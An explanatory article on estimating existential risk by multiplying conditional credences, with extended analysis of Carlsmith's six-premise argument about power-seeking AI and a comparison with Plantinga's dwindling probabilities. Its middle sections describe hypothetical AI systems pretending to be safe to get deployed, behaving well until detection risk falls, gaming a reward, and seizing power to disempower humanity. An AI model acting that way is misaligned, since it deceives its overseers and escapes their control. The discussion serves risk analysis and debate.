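# Estimating existential risk by multiplying credences in premises

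## Credences, conditional probability and the chain rule

An estimate of existential risk is a probability assigned to a disaster from which humanity would never recover. Some researchers make such an estimate by breaking an argument for the disaster into premises, giving each premise a rough probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and multiplying the results. The fullest public record of this procedure is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith multiplied his probabilities for six premises about AI systems that seek power and got about 5% for catastrophe by 2070. Others have applied the procedure to elections and to arguments in the philosophy of religion. The multiplication follows from a theorem of probability theory, so anyone who rejects the product has to find fault with the probabilities or the list of premises.

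### Existential catastrophe

Carlsmith took his definition of existential catastrophe from the philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. Extinction is the clearest example, but an irreversible collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia would also qualify. A dark age that eventually ended would not, however terrible it was. According to *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom probably introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, and his definition already covered both the annihilation of intelligent life from Earth and a drastic, permanent cut in its potential.

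Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues against defining existential catastrophe simply as extinction. Humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the definition would at least have to specify premature extinction. Even then it would miss outcomes that seem about as bad. Greaves's examples include a nuclear war that leaves a small population at subsistence level and no advanced civilisation ever again, and a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to control the whole world permanently.

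The choice of definition affects the number. A forecaster who counts permanent dictatorship will report a higher probability than one who counts only extinction, even if both expect the same future. "Potential" is also loosely defined. Carlsmith explains that Ord deliberately left open whether it means the value of the best future still within reach or the expected value if humanity followed the best possible policy. Carlsmith did not settle this either, and told readers they could substitute their own definition.

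### Credences and frequencies

A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, written as a number between 0 and 1. Titelbaum, in *Precise Credences*, gives the example of his own confidence that he will go to his office tomorrow. He may decide that the trip is not worth the effort, but he thinks it more likely than not that he will go, so his credence is above 0.5. An older tradition, associated with the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, defined credence through betting. On this definition, a woman has credence 0.3 in rain if 30 pence is the price at which she would as readily buy as sell a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. Philosophers no longer tend to define credence this way, because people's betting can fluctuate or misrepresent their confidence, but asking what you would pay for the ticket is still a decent way to estimate your credence.

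A frequency, by contrast, comes from counting. An insurer can count the drivers in a city who had an accident last year and divide by the total number of drivers. Where good counts exist, a sensible person sets her credence close to the frequency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes problems with the view, held by some philosophers, that probability just is frequency. A coin tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias. The 2020 presidential election could happen only once, yet it seemed reasonable beforehand to give each candidate a probability between 0 and 1. A frequency also depends on which class one counts. A man who wants to know his chance of living to 80 belongs to the class of males, the class of non-smokers and many others, each with its own survival rate, and none of these is simply *his*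 rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

Existential catastrophes raise both difficulties in an extreme form, because none is on record. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic: past cases, a theory of how the thing works, or personal judgement. Estimates of asteroid risk can combine past cases and theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls as size rises, and can extrapolate to impacts large enough to end civilisation. For extinction caused by AI, Narayanan and Kapoor find no comparable past events or theory to extrapolate from, so only judgement remains. They conclude that governments should not base policy on the resulting numbers, although they do not object to such forecasting as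 an academic exercise.

One reply, from *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), is that risk managers regularly have to work with imprecise, contested probabilities drawn from experts' qualitative assessments, and that they have nothing better when a choice is unavoidable. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, had no large statistical trials to rely on. This is a good reply, but it shows only that a decision-maker may have to use a rough number, not that the number deserves much trust.

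*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) objects to giving the answer as a single probability. "P(doom)" is shorthand for a person's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for arriving at one. Lohn imagines a die of which someone has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. Going by those faces, she might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But the die could have anywhere from one to four stars, so the probability could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6. A credence of 1/3 leaves out that range, which is a measure of her ignorance. Lohn proposes that analysts report the evidence for an outcome and the evidence against it separately. Forecasters who multiply credences in premises generally use a single number for each premise, so they lose this information at every step.

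### Conditional credence and the chain rule

A conditional credence, written c(B | A), is a person's credence in B on the supposition that A is true. To find it, as Titelbaum describes, she sets aside her actual opinion of A, temporarily adds A to the things she takes to be true, and asks how confident she is in B. She can do this even if she thinks A is very unlikely. She supposes that A is in fact the case, along with whatever that would tell her about the world. For example, she should expect a storm on the supposition that the barometer has fallen. Conditional credence does not call for imagining that she pushes the needle down with a finger, which would give her no reason to expect a storm.

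The conjunction of several claims is the claim that all of them are true together. Conditional credence and conjunction are connected by a ratio:

c(B | A) = c(A & B) / c(A), provided c(A) is greater than 0.

Multiplying both sides by c(A) gives the chain rule for two claims, and one more application gives it for three:

c(A & B & C) = c(A) × c(B | A) × c(C | A & B).

The chain rule holds because, when each conditional credence on the right is written as its ratio, everything cancels except c(A & B & C). The rule extends to longer lists of premises, with the credence in each new premise conditional on all the earlier ones.

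A parent has credence 0.3 that heavy snow will fall overnight. Her credence that the school will close tomorrow is 0.8 given heavy snow and 0.05 without it, since something else, such as a boiler failure, could close the school. If the school closes, for whatever reason, her credence that she will have to stay home from work is 0.6. Her credence that all three things will happen is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.144. Out of 1,000 evenings like this one, she expects heavy snow on 300, heavy snow followed by a closed school on 240, and all three on 144.

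Now suppose that she ignores the conditions and multiplies the credences she has in the three events taken separately. Her plain credence in a closure is an average over the snowy and the snowless cases, (0.8 × 0.3) + (0.05 × 0.7) = 0.275. The rule behind this step is the law of total probability:

c(B) = c(B | A) × c(A) + c(B | not-A) × c(not-A).

If she also has a 0.04 credence in staying home when the school is open, the same law puts her plain credence in staying home at about 0.194. The product of the three plain credences is 0.3 × 0.275 × 0.194, or about 0.016. Her arithmetic is correct, but the result is one ninth of the right answer because she has left out the fact that snow closes schools and closed schools keep parents at home.

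Multiplying plain credences is safe when the claims are independent, meaning that supposing any of them true doesn't change the forecaster's confidence in the others, as with two tosses of a coin she knows to be fair. When one claim makes another more likely, as with the snow, multiplying plain credences gives too low a figure. When one makes another less likely, the figure is too high. For example, if two runners in the same race each have a 0.4 chance of winning outright, the chance that both do is zero, although 0.4 × 0.4 is 0.16. The chain rule doesn't require independence, because the conditional credences already account for any connection between the claims. But the forecaster has to actually suppose the earlier claims true when she sets each conditional credence. If the parent writes 0.275 for "closure, given snow", checking the arithmetic won't reveal the mistake.

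Psychologists have found that people's credences often break these rules. The best-known argument that they ought to follow them is based on betting. Suppose a man gives credence 0.3 to one party's winning a seat, 0.3 to a rival party's winning it, and only 0.5 to one of the two winning. A bettor can buy from him, for 50 pence, a ticket that pays £1 if either party wins, and sell him a £1 ticket on each party for 30 pence. The payouts cancel whatever the result, so the bettor is certain to gain 10 pence. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and none can be made against someone whose credences follow the probability rules. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the axioms fix the starting values only for what is certain and what is impossible. A forecaster can therefore follow the rules while multiplying six credences that are consistent but foolish.

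The law of total probability also applies to calculated risks, because a calculated risk is itself conditional. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argued that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster has given its probability on the assumption that the argument is sound. Suppose the calculated risk is one in a billion, the chance that the calculation contains a serious flaw is one in a thousand, and the risk of disaster if it does is also one in a thousand. The total risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The paper used risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as its test case.

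### Reasons for splitting a forecast into premises

A forecaster could instead give a single probability for the final outcome, which is called a direct estimate. Other people can do little with a direct estimate because it doesn't show how likely the forecaster thinks each premise is. Two people can give the same direct estimate while disagreeing about the premises. Suppose Anna and Ben both put the risk from some future technology at 5%. Anna thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone will manage to build it and a 50% chance of disaster if they do. Ben thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will build it and a 10% chance of disaster if they do. If an engineer unveils a working version tomorrow, and they learn nothing else, Anna's estimate rises to 50% and Ben's to 10%.

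Differing totals can be just as uninformative. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus attributed about 3 percentage points of extinction risk by 2100 to AI as of March 2026, while Ord attributed about 10. Some of that gap may come from definitions, since the Metaculus figure concerns extinction or near-extinction and Ord's concept of catastrophe is wider, and some from different views about how soon powerful AI will arrive or how hard it will be to control, but the totals don't show which. Carlsmith attached numbers to his premises largely for this reason. He thought they would convey his best guesses better, and make disagreement more productive, than a phrase like "significant risk" would. He also asked readers to hold the numbers very lightly.

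Narayanan and Kapoor demand that forecasters who want to influence policy explain their probabilities. Splitting a forecast into premises partly meets this demand, because readers can follow the route to the conclusion and object to a particular step. The credence in each premise may still be a guess, and whether splitting makes the final forecast more accurate is a separate, empirical question.

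The remaining reason is that people skip steps. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* defines a *conjunctive* model of risk as one in which disaster requires several conditions to hold together. Someone who goes straight to the conclusion can easily lose track of how many conditions there are. Carlsmith made this point in defence of his own long list, warning that an argument with very few premises may hide how much has to be true at once. A person who vividly imagines machines taking over may never have asked why anyone would use such machines. If the argument includes a separate premise that people would use them, she has to assign it a probability.

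## The six-premise argument about power-seeking AI and its 5% estimate

Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, an organisation that funds work on risks from AI, and published the draft in April 2021. In the forum post announcing it, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he described its views as rough, unstable and his own rather than his employer's.

Carlsmith worries that an AI system that makes plans may work against people's attempts to stop it if its objectives conflict with what they want. Contamination from a nuclear meltdown, by contrast, is hard to clean up but does nothing to avoid the clean-up crew. Power is useful for almost any objective, so a system that makes plans will usually get further with more money, more computers and nobody able to switch it off. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. Carlsmith left aside faulty systems that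 do not seek power, because he thought people would probably notice and contain them before the harm became existential.

### APS systems and the 2070 deadline

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world that represents with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining or keeping power over people.

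AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans its moves, but its model covers only the board, so it has no strategic awareness. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't an APS system either, unless it produces the plan to advance an objective of its own. But an APS system may consist of many smaller programs working together, and it need not match humans at everything. Carlsmith deliberately made the definition broad enough to include some systems that might pose little threat. This makes APS systems more likely to be built but less likely to take over, so a forecaster who pictures something much more powerful will underestimate the first probability and overestimate the second.

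In Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a form that one reviewer filled in and Carlsmith annotated, the reviewer suggested a neater definition, which would cover any system that can accurately predict which actions would give it lasting power over its users. Carlsmith objected that this would include systems that only answer questions. He also explained that he had tied "advanced" to today's world because everyone's defences may have improved by the time APS systems exist, and a system that would have been formidable in 2021 might then gain little power.

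He chose 2070 as the deadline because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the claims came true. The reasoning doesn't depend on that year, but a later date would raise the overall estimate. Assuming that APS systems are feasible by 2070 would also raise it, to about 7.9%, the product of the other five credences.

### The premises and their credences

The right-hand column below gives the credence that a premise and all those above it are true.

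| Premise, by 2070 | Credence given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
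| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended, high-impact ways (say, causing over $1 trillion of damage) | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave the first premise 65%, based on his own forecast of AI progress, and left the reasoning behind that forecast out of the report. He also listed other forecasts. Under a model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, which starts from the human brain and extrapolates trends in machine learning, the probability of "transformative" AI by 2070 was more than 65%. Metaculus users gave 54% to machines matching human intelligence by 2040. Experts surveyed in 2017 gave inconsistent answers. Depending on the wording, their median credence was above 30% or above 50% that machines would do every task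 better and more cheaply than people by 2066, but only 3% or 10% that labour would be fully automated by then. Carlsmith put little weight on the survey's exact figures. He could imagine going somewhat below 65%, but thought anything under 10% would be oddly confident. He didn't break this premise down further, so his 65% is a direct estimate.

The second premise is that if people can afford to build APS systems, they will have strong incentives to do so. Carlsmith uses "incentive" broadly. If customers want tables and the cheapest tables to make are flammable, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if every customer would prefer a fireproof one. Similarly, companies that don't want planning or strategic awareness could still end up building systems with both. These features might be necessary for valuable work, systems that have them might be the cheapest to build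 with the available training methods, or the features might emerge as a by-product of making systems more sophisticated.

His 20% credence that the second premise is false comes mainly from the chance that hardly any task requires agentic planning and strategic awareness. Translating a document or classifying a protein doesn't seem to, and specialised programs might handle the rest. He also thought that the AI systems of 2021 lacked one or both of these properties, and that this might hint at which kinds of system would matter economically. He expected simpler systems to be important in any case, but the premise fails only if they do nearly all the work.

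The third premise is that building a system that doesn't seek power in misaligned ways is much harder than building one that does but looks good enough to use. Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned if it is unintended and results from a problem with the system's objectives. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in this way under any circumstances. But the premise covers only the situations a system actually meets, and developers can limit both those situations and the system's abilities.

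Carlsmith thought alignment might be hard because machine learning developers search for systems that score well on some measure of behaviour, without directly choosing or understanding the objectives those systems end up with. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, repeats an example in which researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and the agent learned to put a bucket over its head.

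Even so, Carlsmith went no higher than 40%, because fifty years is a long time to make progress and training that strongly selects against visible power-seeking might remove most of the problem. A system could get through by pretending to be safe, but only if it cared about being deployed, stood to gain enough from deployment and escaped detection by people looking for this. If a system wasn't pretending, he expected ordinary testing to reveal many of its faults, and regulation, liability and fear of personal harm to discourage companies from using it if its safety was in doubt. He worried, though, that companies might misjudge how well they could control a very profitable system, or knowingly take the risk because their competitors were taking it.

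Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts the argument, criticises the third and fourth premises because their main defences rely on instrumental convergence. He accepts that power would help with many goals, but denies that an agent will therefore pursue it at any cost. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He says the argument needs agents to be likely to seek so much power that they would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He also told the language model GPT-4o to imagine itself a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

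The GPT-4o test is weak evidence, since a model can recognise the right answer to a hypothetical question and still act badly during a long task. The bank robbery is a better argument. But Carlsmith's fifth premise concerns power-seeking in aggregate, so it could hold if many systems each took a little more power than they should, even if none of them aimed at world domination. A defender of the premise would still have to explain why these smaller seizures would add up to permanent control. A reader who finds Thorstad persuasive can lower the credence in premise 3 or 4 and keep the other credences unchanged.

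The fourth premise assumes that dangerous systems are easier to build than safe ones and tempting to use. Carlsmith said that this assumption greatly raises the probability of serious failures, and he gave the premise 65%. He expected less responsible companies and governments to start using such systems and others to follow to avoid falling behind. He was also pessimistic about international coordination, citing climate change. In favor of a lower probability, he expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings first. He added that the systems might have limited abilities or pursue only short-term goals, and that companies have strong reasons to avoid mistakes that cost a trillion dollars. That is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, somewhat more than the cost of Chernobyl, and far less than the $16 trillion that one estimate put on Covid-19 in the United States.

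For premise 5, the forecaster has to suppose that this damage has already happened. She should therefore imagine a world that had warnings and still failed to prevent a trillion dollars of damage. If she imagines an alert government that acts on the first warning, she is imagining a world where premise 4 is probably false. Carlsmith wrote that things would look "dire" by then, but he still gave premise 5 only 40%, because disempowering everyone is a far larger outcome than a trillion dollars of damage.

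His reasons for doubt are largely practical. A system seeking power needs computers, money, labour and factories. A chip factory costs billions of dollars, experiments take time, and an AI trying to hack computers has to beat the security of its time. A system that outperforms the best individual expert may not outperform a large organisation with good AI of its own. After a frightening failure, governments could recall products or ban whole classes of systems, much as some countries cut back on nuclear power after nuclear accidents. But these responses could fail if AI capabilities increased very quickly, or if safer systems cost so much more that cautious users lost out to reckless ones. Some misaligned systems might also behave well for years after deployment and seek power only once the risk of being caught had fallen.

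Carlsmith gave the last premise 95%, and admitted that he hadn't thought about it very much. It would be false if the systems that took over went on to create a good future. Carlsmith thought it was a mistake to hope for this on the grounds that all sufficiently intelligent minds will arrive at the same, correct values. If you program a system to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't lead it to conclude that it ought to win. He did think that AI systems might one day have interests that matter morally, and that sharing power with them might turn out to be right, but premise 6 is about a loss of power that humanity never chose.

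The six credences multiply to 0.0514, which he reported as about 5%. He added that he would probably raise the estimate by a percentage point or two to allow for routes to catastrophe the premises leave out.

### Carlsmith's cautions

Carlsmith did not think his premises were precise enough for a prediction market, where traders need to know exactly what would settle a bet. "Strong incentives" and "much harder", for example, have no agreed threshold. He encouraged others to write more precise versions, but warned that too much precision can exclude scenarios that ought to count. The vagueness matters more when two people compare estimates than when one person forms her own view, because she can use the same interpretation throughout. Carlsmith also thought the probability of permanent human disempowerment was less ambiguous than the probabilities of the separate premises.

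The reviewer for Open Philanthropy had trouble with that idea. Human extinction and imprisonment by a government of machines clearly count as disempowerment, but the reviewer was unsure about the world of Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which computer emulations of human brains have taken over the economy. Carlsmith answered that it depends on whether the emulations count as human and on how far people intended the change. If power passed to the emulations through many voluntary trades, and most people would have rejected the result on reflection, he considered it an edge case. He also wanted to include futures in which humans are not persecuted but lack the resources to pursue their own ends. Two people could therefore both give premise 5 a credence of 40% with quite different futures in mind.

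The total was also unstable. Carlsmith reported that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In the April 2021 draft, he used low and high figures for every premise and got a range from about 0.1% to about 40%. The decimals in the running product are useful only for checking the multiplication.

He had two further doubts that did not concern any particular premise. Both came from what forecasters call the outside view, which means judging a prediction by how similar predictions usually turn out. First, the whole story felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future are generally wrong, often for reasons nobody discussing them had considered. Second, the people he talked to most about AI risk were his friends and colleagues, and they were in that group largely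 because they were already worried about it. He expected this to distort his judgement in ways he could not easily correct.

Carlsmith tried to "hazily incorporate" both doubts into his credences, but he didn't say which credences he had adjusted or by how much. Readers who share his doubts therefore can't tell whether the 5% already accounts for them or should be lowered further.

Some readers thought his estimate was too low. One commented on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such catastrophe will happen by 2070, which he found far too confident. Carlsmith took the objection seriously and said that 5% could be too low or too high, but he saw nothing strange about being confident that a specific story is false. He would raise his estimate if, for example, an expert community as well established as climate science agreed on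 a much higher figure using models of similar quality, or if people with a record of correctly predicting catastrophes decades ahead gave a higher figure.

### The reworded versions in the appendix

Carlsmith knew that the form of the argument might affect the estimate. People may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case each extra premise lowers the final estimate. They may also answer differently when asked whether things will go well. In an appendix, he therefore restated the argument with three premises, then rewrote both the short and long arguments in terms of things going well.

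The three-premise version keeps premise 1 at 65%. Its second premise is the old premise 3, without assuming strong incentives, and Carlsmith gave it 35%. He gave 20% to the third, that deployed, misaligned systems disempower humans on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe. The product is 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.0455, which he again reported as about 5%.

He lowered the second figure from 40% to 35% because a misaligned system is less likely to look attractive if nobody has much reason to build APS systems. The law of total probability shows what this change commits him to. If x is his credence in the old premise 3 when incentives are weak, then

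0.35 = (0.40 × 0.80) + (x × 0.20), so x = 0.15.

That is a reasonable figure, and it fits his explanation, but the totals are inconsistent. If all six original premises are true, the three in the short version are too, so the short version must be at least as probable as the long one. His credences instead give 4.55% for the short version and 5.14% for the long one. Assigning about 23% to the short version's last premise, instead of 20%, would have removed the inconsistency. The gap is tiny compared with how much his estimate varies with his mood, and rounding may well explain it.

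The positive versions contain even less new information. For the short one he gave 35% to APS systems not becoming feasible, 65% to the alignment premise being false if they do, and 80% to avoiding disempowerment if both earlier safeguards fail. These are simply 100% minus the earlier figures. Humanity avoids this catastrophe if any one of the three holds, so the probabilities of the separate ways of escaping add up:

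0.35 + (0.65 × 0.65) + (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80) = 0.9545.

This necessarily equals 1 minus 0.0455. The six-premise positive version is built the same way, with 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%, and comes to about 95% for the same reason.

If the long list had been pulling Carlsmith's estimate down, a fresh estimate from the short list should have been noticeably higher. But he had already settled on 5%, was used to thinking in terms of the six premises, and said he had tried to make his probabilities consistent across all the versions. Their agreement is therefore almost no evidence that the wording and number of premises make no difference. Carlsmith found the cross-checking somewhat helpful, but did not think the appendix did much to remove these biases.

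A better test would give the three-premise version to people who had never seen the six-premise one, and compare their totals with those of a similar group who rated all six. Rohin Shah, who had given Carlsmith input on earlier stages of the project, wrote in the *Alignment Newsletter* that he filled in his own numbers without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, later revised to about 4%. His result is more independent than the appendix, but he used the same argument, so it can't show whether a shorter list would have given a different answer.

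### The book chapter

In March 2023, Carlsmith's *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* announced a version less than half as long, which became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. In the conclusion, which the announcement quotes, Carlsmith describes the arrival of powerful AI agents within his lifetime as "more likely than not" and puts the overall risk above 10%, up from 5% in the original report. He calls several of the later steps "plausible" without giving them numbers. Riley Harris's 2023 *Summary* of the chapter also gives no separate credences for the later premises.

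The premises hardly changed. Thorstad, who takes his statement of the argument directly from the chapter, lists the same six claims in the same order, with the same 2070 deadline. His wording is close to that of the original report's abstract, and like the abstract it omits the trillion-dollar figure from premise 4. This could affect a reader's estimates. If "high-impact" can mean less than a trillion dollars of damage, premise 4 becomes more likely, but premise 5 becomes less likely because a smaller disaster would have to grow into the loss of all human control.

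Thorstad also drops Carlsmith's supposition that the earlier premises are true. This doesn't affect Thorstad's argument, because he asks whether the premises are well supported and doesn't multiply credences in them. Multiplying the credences would require restoring the suppositions. The fifth and sixth premises barely make sense without them, because "this problem" and "such disempowerment" refer to events that happen only if the earlier premises are true.

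## How conjunction shrinks the total and how dependence limits the shrinking

Carlsmith's six credences average 64%, and only two of them are below half, yet their product is about 5%. Each credence below 100% lowers the running product, and no later credence can raise it. The table below gives the product when a forecaster has the same credence in every premise, assuming the earlier ones are true.

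| Credence in each premise | 3 premises | 6 premises | 10 premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 94% | 90% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 60% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 35% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 11% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

Suppose a conclusion needs six premises, and a reader has 80% credence in each one, assuming the earlier ones are true. She should think the conclusion is nearly three times as likely to be false as true. But she would probably still say that she agreed with the argument, because she thinks each step is likely.

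One can also work backwards from a total to the credences it requires. If six premises have equal credences, each must be about 89% (the sixth root of 0.5) for a total of 50%, and above 98% for a total of 90%. A critic who accepts Carlsmith's 65% for the first premise but thinks the catastrophe he describes is 50% likely needs about 95% on each of the other five, including the two to which Carlsmith gave 40%.

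A long list of premises doesn't by itself make the conclusion improbable. A forecaster with six premises at 90% could merge them into three pairs. If she is consistent, she will give each pair 81%, and the product will still be 53%. An extra premise lowers the total only if it could be false while all the earlier ones are true.

### Limits that hold whatever the dependence

Often a person has a plain credence in each premise and little idea how the premises are connected. She can't calculate the probability of the conjunction, but she can find limits on it. The conjunction is no likelier than its least likely premise, because whenever all the premises are true, that one is true. There is a lower limit too. The probability that the conjunction is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that the separate premises are false. If u stands for the probability that a claim is false, then

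u(A & B & C) ≤ u(A) + u(B) + u(C),

and the same holds for a list of any length.

Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, explains the limits with a matchbox. Two broken matches, of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, must lie lengthwise in a box of length 1. End to end they would measure 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7. They can't overlap by more than 0.8, the length of the shorter match. If the lengths stand for the probabilities of two claims, the overlap is the probability that both are true. That probability is 0.72 if the claims are independent, but the two lengths alone allow any value from 0.7 to 0.8.

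Suppose five premises are each 95% likely, so that each is false in 5 of 100 cases. If no two premises are ever false in the same case, 25 cases contain a false premise and all five premises are true in the other 75. If the premises are all false in the same 5 cases, they are all true in the other 95. The probability of the conjunction is therefore between 75% and 95%. If the premises are independent, it is about 77%, close to the bottom of the range, because rare failures seldom coincide by chance.

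The philosopher Ernest Adams saw why the lower limit matters for reasoning in general. In a valid argument, the conclusion can't be false while the premises are all true, so the conclusion is at least as probable as the conjunction of the premises. Adams called the probability that a claim is false its uncertainty, and the conclusion's uncertainty can't exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties. Edgington, who credits Adams with first recognising the importance of this result, gives the example of a student who reads on a notice board that either Dullard or Bright will give this week's logic lecture. He then meets Bright hurrying away to an appointment and concludes that Dullard is lecturing. If he is at least 99% sure of each premise, he should be at least 98% sure of his conclusion.

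With enough premises this protection disappears. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, any given ticket is almost certain to lose, but it is false that they all will. The million uncertainties add up to 1. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, prove that this worst case is always logically possible when a conclusion depends on every premise. If an argument has ten such premises, each with an uncertainty of 10%, the probability of its conclusion could therefore be zero.

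A conclusion is safer when it would still hold if some of its premises were false. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 say they are Democrats. Concluding that exactly 629 are Democrats would be rash, because a single wrong answer could make that false. Concluding that at least 600 are Democrats is much safer, because that would still be true after a couple of dozen mistakes. Carlsmith's conjunction is like the exact count, because it is false if any one of his six premises is false.

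For premises that are merely more likely than not, the limits are too wide to be much use. Six premises at 60% have uncertainties that add up to 240%, so the probability that all six are true could be anywhere from zero to 60%. A forecaster who wants a narrower range needs to know something about how the premises are connected. Assuming independence would give her a single figure, but Adams and Levine point out that independence is an inductive assumption. She needs evidence for it, because it doesn't follow from the laws of probability.

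### Two kinds of chemical plant

Suppose an accident at a chemical plant requires six safeguards to fail, and an insurer doesn't know how well the plant is run. She has 50% credence that it is badly run, in which case each safeguard has a 90% chance of failing, and 50% credence that it is better run, in which case each has a 30% chance. In either case, the safeguards fail independently of one another.

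The insurer's credence that any particular safeguard will fail is 60%, the average of 90% for a badly run plant and 30% for a better one. Multiplying six of these credences together gives 4.7%. But the chance that all six safeguards fail is 0.9⁶, or 53.1%, at the badly run plant and 0.3⁶, or 0.07%, at the better one. The average of these is 26.6%, more than five times as high as 4.7%.

She went wrong by keeping her credence at 60% after supposing that earlier safeguards had failed. Of 1,000 plants like this one, she expects 500 to be badly run. The first safeguard fails at 450 of those and at 150 of the other 500. So if she supposes that the first safeguard has failed, her credence that the plant is badly run should rise to 450 out of 600, or 75%. Her credence that the second will fail should then be (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.3), which also happens to be 75%. Each further failure she supposes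 should raise her credence that the plant is badly run.

| Safeguard | Credence that the plant is badly run, if all earlier safeguards fail | Credence that this safeguard fails, if all earlier ones do | Running product | Running product at a constant 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 45% | 36% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 37.8% | 21.6% |
| 4 | 96% | 88% | 33.2% | 13.0% |
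| 5 | 99% | 89% | 29.6% | 7.8% |
| 6 | Over 99% | 90% | 26.6% | 4.7% |

The failures are dependent for the insurer because she doesn't know how the plant is managed, even though no safeguard affects another. Each failure is evidence about the management, and so about the remaining safeguards. If she knew which kind of plant it was, the failures would be independent for her as well, and she could correctly raise 90% or 30% to the sixth power.

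The mistake gets worse as the list gets longer. With 20 safeguards, the right answer is about 6%, almost all of it from the badly run plants, while using 60% for every safeguard gives about 0.004%. Her conditional credences level off near 90%, so each added safeguard still shrinks the total, but much less than multiplying by 60% would.

Dependence can also make the right answer lower than the product of the plain credences. Suppose instead that three of the safeguards are automatic and three rely on staff, and that the plant had money to look after only one set. The insurer doesn't know which. The neglected safeguards each have a 90% chance of failing and the others a 30% chance, so her plain credence in each failure is again 60%. The chance that all six fail is 0.9³ × 0.3³, about 2%, whichever set the plant neglected. If the automatic safeguards all failed, she should expect that the plant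 spent its money on training staff, which makes the other three safeguards less likely to fail.

Carlsmith's premises may well be connected both positively and negatively. Fierce competition between AI developers would make them more likely to deploy a dangerous system and less willing to withdraw it once it starts causing damage, which connects his fourth and fifth premises positively. But serious damage might also frighten governments into preventing anything worse, as Carlsmith noted, which would be a negative connection. Because his credences are conditional, these connections count against his 5% only if he overlooked or misjudged them.

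### Plantinga's dwindling probabilities

Two decades before Carlsmith's report, *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000) started a dispute among philosophers of religion over the same arithmetic. Alvin Plantinga, the Christian philosopher who wrote it, doubted that historical evidence alone could justify firm Christian belief. In the section *Why Necessary?*, he took an argument roughly based on the work of Richard Swinburne, another Christian philosopher, and broke it into six claims. He gave each claim a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true and given background knowledge that didn't depend on faith.

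| Claim | Probability, given the claims above it |
|---|---|
| God exists | At least 0.9 |
| God would make some kind of revelation to humanity | 0.9 to 1 |
| Jesus's teachings can sensibly be extended to the central Christian doctrines | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Jesus rose from the dead | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| God raised him in order to endorse his teachings | 0.9 |
| The extension of his teachings to those doctrines is true | 0.7 to 0.9 |

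Plantinga considered these figures generous. Swinburne himself had concluded only that God's existence was more probable than not. Plantinga found that the central doctrines had a probability of at least 0.21 using the bottom of each range, and at least 0.35 using the midpoints. He named the difficulty the principle of dwindling probabilities. Someone making a historical case has to multiply the probabilities of her claims, because showing that a claim is probable doesn't allow her to treat it as known when she moves on to the next.

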